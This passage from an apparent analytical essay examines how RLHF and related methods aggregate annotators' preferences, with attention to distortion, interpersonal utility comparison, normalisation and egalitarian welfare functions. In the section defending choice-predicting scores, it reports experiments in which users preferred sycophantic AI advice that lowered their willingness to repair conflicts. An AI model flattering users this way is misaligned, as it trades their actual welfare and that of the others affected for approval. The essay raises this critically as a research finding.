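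Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when coin flips would give 50. Error or differences in taste could explain this, and we can't distinguish them if each annotator answers each question only once. Asking annotators some questions again could help. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

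### When both responses are acceptable

A forced comparison always produces a winner, even if the annotator would have been happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, so participants could accept as many as they liked. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, many about religion, language or politics. For 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. For 23 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to all three.

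Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can make annotators appear to agree, as RLHF assumes they do. Their study does not test this, because no participant made a forced choice. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65 percent. If they had accepted responses independently at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, close to the 79 percent observed. That result therefore shows that people accept many responses, but it is weak evidence that they agree on which ones.

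Cases where annotators find both responses acceptable also don't undermine distortion as a yardstick by themselves. Choosing either response loses no welfare if both have equal utility for everyone. If people accept both but like one much better, their comparison contains useful information that a yes-or-no rating would miss.

The ratings have a fixed reference point, which comparisons lack. A person's choice between two responses can be the same whether both are excellent or both are useless. If only acceptability mattered, so that an acceptable response had a utility of 1 and any other had 0, a response's acceptance rate would be its average welfare. A developer could then choose the response with the highest acceptance rate, with no distortion.

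### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences represent human values poorly, an objection that applies even to annotators who answer carefully and consistently. A preference is what philosophers call a thin concept, because it shows that one option is better than another but not why. Values such as honesty, humour or health are thick concepts, which combine description with evaluation. On this view, people judge options by several values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then choose. A comparison records only the choice, so a developer cannot tell which value drove it and therefore cannot easily predict what the annotator would endorse in a new situation.

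The weighing may also fail to produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better, yet not regard them as equally good. If one option improved slightly, a person who had been indifferent would choose it, but a person who could not compare the two might still be unable to choose.

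An annotator might face a small version of this problem when comparing an honest, discouraging response with a kind, evasive one, but must still give an answer. If such answers split evenly, the fitted model assigns both responses the same reward, as it would if the annotators were indifferent. But calculating average welfare requires a single number for each person, and these annotators may not have one.

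*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this objection and adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

The objection is strongest for prompts that involve conflicting values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade values off against each other. Their alternative still requires aggregation, because people who disagree about responses will often disagree about what makes a good assistant. A model also has to produce some response even when an annotator cannot rank the options.

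### The defence: a score that predicts choices

A defender of distortion can reply that the proofs by Gölz and colleagues need only a score for each person and response that predicts choices through the Bradley–Terry model. The score need not measure welfare, and it can come from anywhere. The theorems would still hold if people built their preferences on the spot or couldn't explain them. Gölz and colleagues also describe the people making comparisons as users, so the relevant population need not be paid annotators applying a company's guidelines.

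Under this reply, the comparison between NLHF and RLHF still holds as a result about how well each method serves the average of a hidden score, and random errors and non-attitudes are no longer objections. Defining the population as users also makes it more plausible that people are choosing for themselves, although a developer who trains on paid annotators' choices would still have to show that users would choose the same way. The reply does not help with wording effects like the one in the reactor pair, where a person's score depends on how someone phrases the request.

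But it gives more force to Alipour and Goyal's complaint about using a ratio when choices depend only on differences. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing that a developer could observe. Suppose everyone gives one response a score of 0.1 and another 0.3. Picking the worse one loses a factor of 3. Add 0.5 to both, and people make exactly the same choices, but the factor falls to 1.33. The worst-case bound covers both versions. The loss in any particular case, though, is undefined until someone decides what a score of zero means. With welfare, zero could mean that a response does the person no good. A score that merely predicts choices has no such natural zero. (Whether one person's 0.3 equals another's is a separate problem.)

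The larger problem is that people may choose what does not serve them, even when they are users deciding for themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read about an interpersonal conflict and were randomly assigned to see AI advice that either affirmed the user's actions or did not. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not.

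Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic advice about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again. But they were less willing to repair the conflict, by 28 percent in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second. Stated intentions are an imperfect measure of welfare, and refusing to apologise is sometimes right. Some of the harm may also fall on the other party to the conflict, who isn't counted in an average over users.

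If users' choices follow their quality ratings, a rule with a perfect distortion of 1 on the score that predicts those choices would choose the flattering advice. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary, though not sufficient, for successful alignment to a varied population. A high average may not even be necessary when the score only predicts choices, because a model that flattered its users less would score lower and might serve them better.

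## Can the utilities of different annotators be compared?

Even if every annotator's choices track their own welfare, averaging requires a gain of 0.1 for one annotator to count as much as a gain of 0.1 for another. In the 60/40 population, A is the better response because a gain of 1 for 40 people outweighs a loss of 0.1 for 60. But B would be better if one unit on the majority's scale were worth more than about 6.7 units on the minority's. Even error-free choices contain no information about this exchange rate.

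### The objection from economics

Economists once argued that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, because an extra pound matters less to people the more they already have. Robbins (1932) accepted that each person values additional income less as their income grows, but rejected the comparison between people. Observers who disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another can ask that person or watch them choose. But they can't find out whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another gets from £2,000 by asking both people, because neither can observe the other's experience.

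Robbins found it convenient to assume, as democracies do for many purposes, that people in similar circumstances can be equally satisfied, and he didn't conclude that people should stop making such comparisons. But no evidence could refute someone who claimed that members of their own caste got ten times as much satisfaction as others from the same income, so the assumption of equality is a value judgment. Robbins later described the practical implications of the dispute as very slender, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment reprinted in 1997. They are larger for annotator feedback, where the exchange rate can determine which response a model should give.

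Kenneth Arrow built the objection into the foundations of social choice theory. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare, so only each person's ranking counts. A rule for combining rankings then had to meet five conditions:

- It works for every admissible combination of individual rankings.
- An option that rises in people's rankings does not fall in the group's ranking.
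- The group's choice from a set of options depends only on how people rank the options in that set.
- No group preference is fixed in advance, whatever people want.
- No single person dictates the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. He illustrated the third condition with the Borda rule, which fails it. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and one voter ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second and so on, x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y withdraws and the points run from 3 to 1, x and z tie at 7, even though every voter ranks y below x.

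The Borda rule in effect treats the number of candidates a voter ranks between x and z as a sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. RLHF's rewards follow the Borda order, so they rely on the same proxy for preference strength.

### A common unit and a common zero

Arrow's assumption is an extreme one, and later theorists asked how much comparability various welfare judgments need. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, credit the standard classification to Amartya Sen and Kevin Roberts. It sorts assumptions by how freely one may change each person's utility function without losing any meaningful information. A welfare judgment is meaningful only if it survives all the permitted changes. Four cases matter here:

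| What people's scales share | Changes that lose no information | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and only rankings count | Any change that preserves each person's ranking | Votes and ranks |
| Nothing, but differences within each person's scale count | Multiply each person's utilities by their own positive number and add their own constant | One person's gains with the same person's losses |
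| A unit | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each person | Which of two policies has the higher average welfare |
| A unit and a zero | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number | The ratio of two policies' average welfare |

Ranking policies by average welfare needs only a common unit. If each person's utilities shift by a constant of their own, the average welfare of every policy shifts by the mean of those constants, c, and the difference between any two policies stays the same. Distortion needs more, because it is a ratio, and the shift changes it from W(x)/W(y) to

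$$\frac{W(x)+c}{W(y)+c}$$

Temperature in Celsius works the same way. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees is meaningful, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary.

For instance, if everyone's utility is 0.5 for one response and 0.05 for another, picking the worse one reduces total utility by a factor of 10. Adding 0.5 to both utilities lowers that factor to about 1.8. Both versions satisfy the usual assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so that assumption can't determine which version is right.

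The distortion proofs rule out negative utilities, so zero has to be at or below the worst response for every person. The natural zero for welfare is no benefit, which is too high because some responses are worse than no response at all. The further zero is set below the worst response, the smaller every ratio becomes.

Additive regret avoids this problem. It is the difference between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare that a rule delivers:

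$$\max_{\pi} W(\pi)-W(\pi_f)$$

In the example above, the regret is 0.45 both before and after the shift. Regret can also be usefully bounded in the worst case. With two responses and β = 5, choosing the majority's response never loses more than about 0.21 in average welfare. In the worst case, 42 percent of annotators prefer A by 1 and 58 percent prefer B by 0.35, which produces a tied vote. If the 58 percent have utilities of 0 for A and 0.35 for B, and the others have 1 for A and 0 for B, then A's average welfare is 2.04 times B's. If the 58 percent instead have 0.65 for A and 1 for B, the ratio is 1.36, but the regret from picking B is still 0.21.

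Regret still needs a common unit, and it treats small stakes differently from a ratio. If the best response has an average welfare of 0.02 and a rule delivers 0.01, the rule loses half of the available welfare, but its regret is only 0.01. For a single prompt where nobody has much at stake, regret seems closer to what a developer should care about. Using regret also avoids the need to justify a zero point for utility, which no choice could reveal.

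### Three conventions for the unit

Distortion theorists usually fix the scale by assumption. Anshelevich and colleagues describe unit sum as the usual choice in classical voting. It requires each person's utilities to add up to 1. Under unit range, each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The alignment papers require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which Gölz and colleagues note is a weaker assumption than either unit sum or unit range.

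The weaker assumption is a cap on how much anyone can have at stake. It doesn't give people equal stakes, so it allows the 60/40 population. The three conventions give different results for the running example:

| Convention | The 60: A, B | The 40: A, B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.4, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Unit sum | 0.44, 0.56 | 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
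| Unit range | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A rule that picks B therefore falls short of the best possible welfare by a factor of 2.13 under the first convention and 2 under the second, but achieves it under the third.

Unit sum agrees with the original utilities here only because of where the zero lies. If both of the majority's utilities were 0.4 lower, at 0 and 0.1, their choices would stay the same, but unit sum would rescale the utilities to 0 and 1, and B would win. Unit sum also gives picky people more influence. With 100 responses, someone who likes only one has a utility of 1 for it, while someone who likes 50 equally, and the rest not at all, has a utility of only 0.02 for each of the 50. It is hard to see why being easy to please should reduce a person's influence, or how to apply this convention to a language model with practically unlimited responses.

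Unit range doesn't depend on the zero, but it does depend on the list of responses. Add a third response, C, with a utility of 0 for everybody. The majority's utilities now range from 0 to 0.5, so rescaling gives them 0.8 for A and 1 for B. The averages become 0.88 for A and 0.60 for B, and A wins again. Adding a response that nobody wants has changed the winner, and Arrow's third condition forbids this kind of dependence.

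### Sharper choosers count for more

Noisy choices contain some information about intensity, but they provide a common unit for comparing annotators' utilities only if the analyst assumes the same β for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from β times the utility difference, and choices alone can't separate the two factors. An annotator with a β of 50 and a utility difference of 0.1 behaves exactly like one with a β of 5 and a difference of 1.

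In the 60/40 population with β = 5, A wins about 62 percent of comparisons. If the 60 annotators instead have a β of 50 and all utilities stay the same, they pick B more than 99 percent of the time, and A's win rate drops to about 40 percent. B already leads when their β is 16, roughly three times that of the minority. Each response's average welfare is unchanged, so a rule that relies on win rates switches to the worse response only because the majority chooses more reliably.

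More data from each annotator would not solve this. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough repeated comparisons by one person would reveal their utilities up to an added constant, which would allow a perfect distortion of 1. This assumes β is known. If β varies between people in unknown ways, even unlimited repetition reveals only each person's utilities multiplied by their own β, and adding these up gives more weight to people with a higher β.

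The assumption of a common β has a precedent in economics. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as a common unit of utility. Psychologists typically define it as the change that a person identifies correctly 75 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.1/β, so assuming a common β means assuming that everyone has the same just-noticeable difference. When the majority has a β of 50 and the minority a β of 5, each group prefers its own response by about 4.5 just-noticeable differences. Measured in this unit, both groups have the same amount at stake, so the majority's response has the higher total utility.

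Argenziano and Gilboa defend this unit formally. They assume that a person strictly prefers one option to another only if the utility difference exceeds that person's threshold. They also assume an axiom called Consistency, under which society prefers a change that affects only one person exactly when that person does. Under their other assumptions, society must then maximise a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their threshold, so people who notice smaller differences count for more. Argenziano and Gilboa think this fits common moral intuitions. For example, a disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and the entrance, while another driver may not.

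The argument shows that choices can supply a common unit, contrary to what Robbins's objection suggests. But someone still has to decide that one noticeable step should count equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that comparable utility differences alone do not determine what society should prefer. Their axiom also concerns goods that one person can receive without affecting anyone else. Such cases are rare when a single policy serves all users, although they might arise with a personalised model.

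How well people notice a difference is also a poor guide to how much it matters to them. A professional editor may reliably detect small differences in style that barely affect their welfare, while a patient may struggle to tell two medical answers apart even though much depends on the choice. An annotator who always picks the shorter response makes no random errors, so their choices have the maximum possible influence on every win rate.

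NLHF's guarantee weakens when β varies, but it doesn't disappear. The inequality behind it holds for each annotator separately, so if every β lies between a lowest value and a highest value, the distortion is at most

$$\frac{\beta_{\max}/4}{\sigma(\beta_{\min})-\frac12}$$

The bound is 2.53 when everyone has a β of 5, about 10 when β ranges from 0.5 to 5, and about 25 when β ranges from 5 to 50. The bound grows without limit as the lowest β approaches zero, because people who choose at random have no influence, however much they have at stake.

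### Why a rating scale does not fix the problem

A developer could ask annotators to score each response from 0 to 100 instead of comparing responses. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) studies the common practice of averaging such ratings to compare text-generating systems. It points out that people can use the same scale differently. For example, one annotator's scores might all lie between 0 and 10 while another's lie between 90 and 100.

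The harm this does depends on who rates what. If both annotators score every response, the gap of 90 points cancels out when responses are ranked by average score. But in large datasets different people usually score different responses, and a response can then rank high because its annotator was generous. Differences in spread cause problems even when everyone rates everything. An annotator who uses the full scale has ten times the influence of one who stays between 45 and 55, and we can't tell from the scores whether the first annotator cares more or just uses more extreme numbers.

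One common correction is z-scoring, which subtracts each person's mean score and divides by the spread of their scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that scores need not follow a normal distribution. A more basic problem is that z-scoring gives everyone the same spread, however much they have at stake. With only two responses, it turns each person's ratings into +1 and −1, so it selects B in the running example, as unit range does.

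Asking people to rate each response relative to a shared reference text helps only partly, because one reference can fix a common zero but not a common unit. A common unit needs two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a 2003 theorem by Craig Boutilier that gives sufficient conditions for comparing utilities. The main condition is that all annotators agree on the best and worst outcomes and give each the same utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that machine translation might meet this condition if annotators see a correct and an incorrect translation. Open-ended writing cannot, because people have different ideas of what a good text is. In the running example, the majority's best response is B and the minority's is A, so the two groups have no common best outcome to fix the top of the scale.

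Their own proposal is to have each annotator read a sample of texts from two systems and estimate the probability of preferring one system to the other. They tested it on stories written by humans and by several sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The method recovered all five preferences they expected from earlier research, while average ratings on a five-point scale recovered only two. This is good evidence that it detects differences in quality. But an average of these probabilities is still a win rate, so it can't show whether a minority has more at stake than a majority.

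### Signals of intensity

Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an annotator takes to answer could also show how strongly they prefer one response, since quick decisions may indicate strong preferences. Response times could help to order one annotator's preferences by strength. Comparing them across annotators raises the original problem, because a slow answer can come from a close decision or from a slow reader. Adjusting for each person's usual speed removes some of the effect of reading speed, but it also removes the difference between someone who cares about most prompts and someone who cares about few.

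Annotators could also mark some of their preferences as strong. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) analyse such ballots in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*. They give the example of two people who both rank pizza above steak and burgers, one with a mild preference and the other a vegetarian for whom pizza is the only real option. In their metric distortion model, a preference is strong if the preferred option is at most α times as far from the voter as the next one. Voters can therefore fill in the ballot by considering only their own distances, without comparing themselves with anyone else.

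If marking strong preferences is voluntary, the best distortion guarantee for a rule without randomisation remains 3, as with plain rankings, because voters may mark none. If everyone must mark them, a lower distortion becomes possible. With two options and α = 1/2, for example, the lower bound falls to 2. Anshelevich and colleagues report that a rule can achieve about 1.41 with two options if it has the exact ratio of each voter's distances.

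These are improvements, but the common unit comes from the model's assumption that one person's distance of 1 is as bad as another's, not from the ballots. An annotator's "strongly prefer" does not by itself express an amount that can be compared across annotators.

Anshelevich and colleagues also survey rules that ask each voter for a few numerical utilities. With one question per voter, the best distortion that a deterministic rule can guarantee falls from the order of m² to the order of m, where m is the number of options. On the order of log² m questions per voter are enough to keep the distortion from growing with m. These results don't require normalization, but they assume the reported numbers are already comparable.

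### Equal scales as a rule of fairness

One reply is to defend equal scales as fair without claiming that they measure welfare. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz collects the reasons theorists give for normalizing. The main moral reason is that it resembles giving everyone one vote and an equal say. Without it, a rule that maximises total utility favours whoever has the largest utilities, and people can gain influence by exaggerating theirs. Aziz also lists the difficulty of proving good worst-case bounds without normalization, a reason he calls somewhat self-serving.

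The fairness argument is persuasive as a defence against exaggeration, and it fits Robbins's view that equality between people is a convention. But giving everyone's utilities the same range ignores real differences in stakes. If every student's utilities had to range from 0 to 1 on the college-advice chatbot's question about financial aid, the reading time wealthier students saved would count for as much as the information poorer students lost, and the majority would win.

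Equalising ranges over many prompts would be more reasonable. A student could then have little at stake in the question about aid and more in another. But developers would have to record who made each comparison and observe each person on many prompts. Someone who uses a chatbot for entertainment would also still get the same weight as someone who relies on it in a crisis.

Aziz shows that a weaker guarantee holds without a common unit. Suppose a policy achieves at least half of the best possible average welfare under some normalization. Then no other available policy can give every person more than twice as much utility, since that would more than double the average. This conclusion compares each person only with themselves, so it still holds if any one person's utilities are multiplied by a positive number, and therefore even if the normalization's exchange rates were wrong. But it still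 needs a zero for each person, and it rules out little when people disagree. In the running example, B passes this test perfectly because any move towards A makes 60 people worse off, even though B gives the other 40 nothing.

### Every rule weighs people somehow

Another reply is that everyone who aggregates preferences faces this problem. Halpern and colleagues observe that fitting a single reward implicitly fixes trade-offs while hiding how it does so. Majority voting makes such trade-offs too. With two responses, it gives the same result as averaging utilities under unit range, so the majority's choice maximises welfare if everyone has an equal amount at stake. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that interpersonal comparisons are legitimate in the theory of voting, and criticises the usual practice of judging voting rules by whether they satisfy formal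 conditions.

This reply works against anyone who presents majority voting as a neutral way to measure welfare. But it doesn't show which weights are right, and it doesn't support weights that depend on how consistently people choose. Harsanyi's theorem, a well-known argument for adding up utilities, doesn't determine the weights either. A defender of majority voting can also say that votes should count equally because people have equal standing, whatever they have at stake. On that view, the loss of average welfare in the 60/40 population isn't evidence that the vote went wrong.

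Developers who want to maximise average welfare can still check how much the verdict depends on the exchange rate. In the running example, the verdict flips at a rate of about 6.7, so a developer who is confident that the two scales differ by less than a factor of three can prefer A without knowing the exact rate. If the minority's preference for A were only 0.2, the verdict would flip at about 1.3, and the case for A would depend almost entirely on an assumption about the rate that no comparison data can test.

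## Is average welfare the right benchmark?

Even if a gain of 1 means the same for every annotator, developers still have to decide when one person's gain makes up for another's loss. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the choice with two responses. The first gives everyone a utility of 2, while the second gives half of the population 3 and the other half 1. Both have an average welfare of 2, so distortion treats them as equally good, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first.

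### What Harsanyi proved

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which suits language models, because a policy is a lottery over responses. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
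- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. (Economists call this Pareto indifference.)

Harsanyi proved that society's value for a policy π must then be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u_i(y)]+c$$

Pareto indifference means that V can depend only on the individual expected utilities. V and those expected utilities are all linear in the policy's probabilities, so V must be a weighted sum of the expected utilities, plus a constant.

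The premises allow unequal weights, and even zero or negative ones, unless society must also side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society would want to maximise the average.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the second premise, that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose half of a chatbot's users value only response A, the other half value only response B, and society considers A and B equally good. Under this premise, society must be indifferent between always giving A and giving each response half of the time. But always giving A leaves half of the users with nothing. Diamond argued that a fair lottery is better because it gives each person a chance. His objection is stronger for a chatbot than for a single draw, since regular users would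 actually get their preferred response in about half of their conversations.

### What the theorem adds up

Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that these utilities don't necessarily measure how well off people are, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

Suppose people are cautious, and the expected square root of their welfare predicts which gambles they choose. The weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem is then a sum of those square roots. If the 2, 3 and 1 in the example are amounts of welfare, the equal response scores √2, or about 1.41, and the unequal one averages (√3 + 1)/2, or about 1.37. A society that satisfied all of Harsanyi's premises and weighted everyone equally would choose the equal response, although average welfare is the same for both. So the theorem supports a weighted sum of the utilities that predict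 people's choices between gambles, and those utilities need not be amounts of welfare.

Harsanyi replied that people take risks for things that matter to them, so we can infer how strongly they want something from the gambles they accept. The dispute is about whether people are cautious only because of how much the outcomes matter to them, or also because they dislike risk itself.

Applying Harsanyi's theorem to annotator feedback raises another problem, because the theorem relies on preferences over gambles, and annotators don't choose between gambles. Distortion analysis uses one number per person and response to predict choice errors, to value a randomised policy by its expectation, and to measure welfare. The theorem gives no reason to think that a number estimated from choice errors can be used for the other two purposes.

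Alignment researchers nevertheless rely on Harsanyi's theorem. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it to justify training for population-average utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it to justify considering only weighted sums. The second use is closer to what Harsanyi proved, since it leaves the weights open.

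RLHF can also produce a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that nobody chose. Aouad and colleagues prove this for utilities that are linear in a response's features, when the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The weight on each unit of a person's utility falls as their choices become more predictable, so RLHF discounts strong preferences. The sign estimator, which Aouad and colleagues propose instead, recovers the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric. In a simulation with artificial personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 percent to 8 percent.

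### Welfare functions that favour the worse off

The main rivals to the average can be written as one family, the power means:

$$M_p(y)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(y)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p = 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's utilities:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}u_i(y)\right)^{1/n}$$

As p falls towards minus infinity, the goal becomes maximin, which means choosing the response with the highest min u_i(y), the utility of the worst-off person. The table applies these measures to the two responses from the example and to a third that gives half the population a utility of 4 and the rest a utility of 1.

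| Measure | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | 4 for half, 1 for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Power mean with p = −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Worst-off person | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When one half drops from 2 to 1, the measures differ in how much the other half must get to make up for it. The amount is 3 under the average and 4 under Nash welfare, while with p = −1 no finite amount is enough.

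These benchmarks also need different comparisons between people. Nash welfare needs no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number never changes its ranking. But it depends heavily on where zero lies. Maximin only requires someone to judge who is worst off.

None of these measures favors the majority's choice, response B, in the 60/40 population. Response A has a Nash welfare of 0.58 and gives its worst-off annotators a utility of 0.4, while B scores 0 on both measures because 40 people get nothing from it. Average welfare and the egalitarian measures can rank responses differently when the one with the higher total welfare leaves some people badly off.

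How often that happens depends on whether the same people lose each time. If the two halves take turns getting 4 and 1 across many prompts, everyone averages 2.5, while a developer who applied maximin to each prompt separately would give everyone only 2. If the same half always gets 1, the inequality persists. An egalitarian should therefore look at each person's total over many prompts, which again requires a record of who made which comparisons.

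### From maximin to limits on harm

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, an early attempt to train a language model on an egalitarian goal. The method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward r_g to each group g, and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group that fares worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]$$

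Maximin training maximizes the welfare of the worst-off group, with the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It protects a minority that pooled training would outvote, but it ignores how small that minority is. Suppose one response gives 99 percent of users a welfare of 0.90 and the other 1 percent 0.40, while a second response gives everyone 0.41. Maximin chooses the second, which lowers average welfare from about 0.90 to 0.41 to give 1 percent of users an extra 0.01. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups, because a badly served person in a well-served group gets no protection.

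Later work kept the idea of learning several rewards but put less emphasis on the worst-off group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed a family of rules for combining individual rewards, all of which satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. They also considered annotators who misreport their preferences to gain influence, and designed a system of charges that makes honest reporting the best strategy. Maximin is particularly vulnerable to manipulation because people can gain control of the outcome by pretending to be the worst off. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes other researchers' versions of DPO, which avoid a single compromise by inferring hidden groups of annotators and training a policy for each.

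Wojtowicz and colleagues treat maximin as an extreme case of a more flexible goal. They maximise a weighted sum of utilities, but require each person's welfare to stay above a floor:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_n w_n U_n(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_n(\pi)\ge b_n\ \text{ for every person } n$$

U_n is person n's average welfare over all the prompts the model will face, measured relative to picking at random between two responses. A floor of zero on U_n means nobody does worse than under random choice. Setting the highest common floor that some policy can meet gives maximin. The solution still maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight on people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Unlike Harsanyi's fixed weights, this extra weight depends on which policies are available.

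They tested the approach on four datasets of human choices. One of them, Community Alignment, covers language-model responses, and they estimated separate preferences for each of its 2,387 annotators. The policy with the highest average welfare, RLHF, and random dictatorship (which follows the wishes of an annotator drawn at random) all left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare removed this harm but lowered the average, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of that drop came from a small number of annotators whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. When people chose very consistently, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly, although it is meant to discourage lying.

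These results rely on only 15 features per response and on preferences estimated from each annotator's own choices, so some of the apparent harm may be estimation error. Still, they show that a good average can hide losses in real preference data.

Protection can greatly reduce average welfare when two groups want opposite things. In the 60/40 population, picking at random between A and B gives the majority 0.45 and the minority 0.5. If this were the only prompt, a floor of zero would permit only one policy, an even mix of A and B, and average welfare would fall from 0.64 to 0.47. With many prompts, the majority could make up its small loss on other prompts, and the floor might not reduce average welfare at all.

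### The best voting rule depends on the welfare function

Choosing a different welfare function can also change which aggregation rule works best. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) study this for voters who rank m options. They assume that voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, which favours no option in advance. The goal is to maximise the expected power mean of voters' utilities for the winner.

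With many voters, they prove, the best rule is always a scoring rule, which gives each option a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking and picks the option with the most points. The best score for place k is

$$s_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U_{(k)}^{\,p}-1}{p}\right]$$

where U₍ₖ₎ is the utility of the option that a voter ranks in place k. For Nash welfare, the logarithm of U₍ₖ₎ replaces the fraction. With four options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives the first two columns of scores below, rescaled to run from 1 to 0. The last column is the limit as p falls towards minus infinity, which requires utilities to stay above some positive minimum.

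| Place in a voter's ranking | Average | Nash welfare | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best scores for average welfare are those of the Borda rule, and RLHF's rewards put responses in the same order as that rule. Under these assumptions, then, RLHF's ranking is the best one for average welfare. For Nash welfare, last places count more heavily against a response. In the limit, the best rule is veto, which picks the response that the fewest people rank last.

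Armstrong and Mattei also ran simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, and found no standard scoring rule that came close to the best result for every welfare function. When they placed voters and options at random in a space and made utility fall with distance, the best scores often had shapes their formula did not predict. They acknowledge that real voters are not independent. This matters for annotators because independence rules out groups with shared interests, such as a minority that loses on prompt after prompt.

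Developers who wanted to use one of the other scoring rules would face a practical obstacle, because veto scores can't be computed from pairwise win rates, as Borda scores can. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks B last. If instead all six possible rankings are equally common, the win rates are the same, but each response is ranked last by a third of the annotators. The veto rule picks B in the first population and produces a three-way tie in the second.

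### What one comparison per annotator cannot show

The same obstacle affects every egalitarian goal. If annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. With one anonymous comparison per person, the data look the same in both cases.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models each response as a list of numerical features and a person's utility as a weighted sum of those features. It proves that, in this model, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare, but not to find out how unequally a response affects people.

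For example, suppose half of one population wants brief answers, half wants long ones, and nobody cares about tone. In another population, half want a formal tone, half want a casual one, and nobody cares about length. A developer asks people to choose between "brief and formal" and "long and casual", or between "brief and casual" and "long and formal". Both questions split both populations evenly. But a very brief answer in a neutral tone would divide the first population and leave the second indifferent.

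Asking each person both questions solves the problem. In the first population, everyone picks the same length twice, while in the second, everyone picks the same tone twice. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, and so to pursue any welfare function that depends on it. A single comparison also works if people say whether their preference is strong, under almost any definition of "strong".

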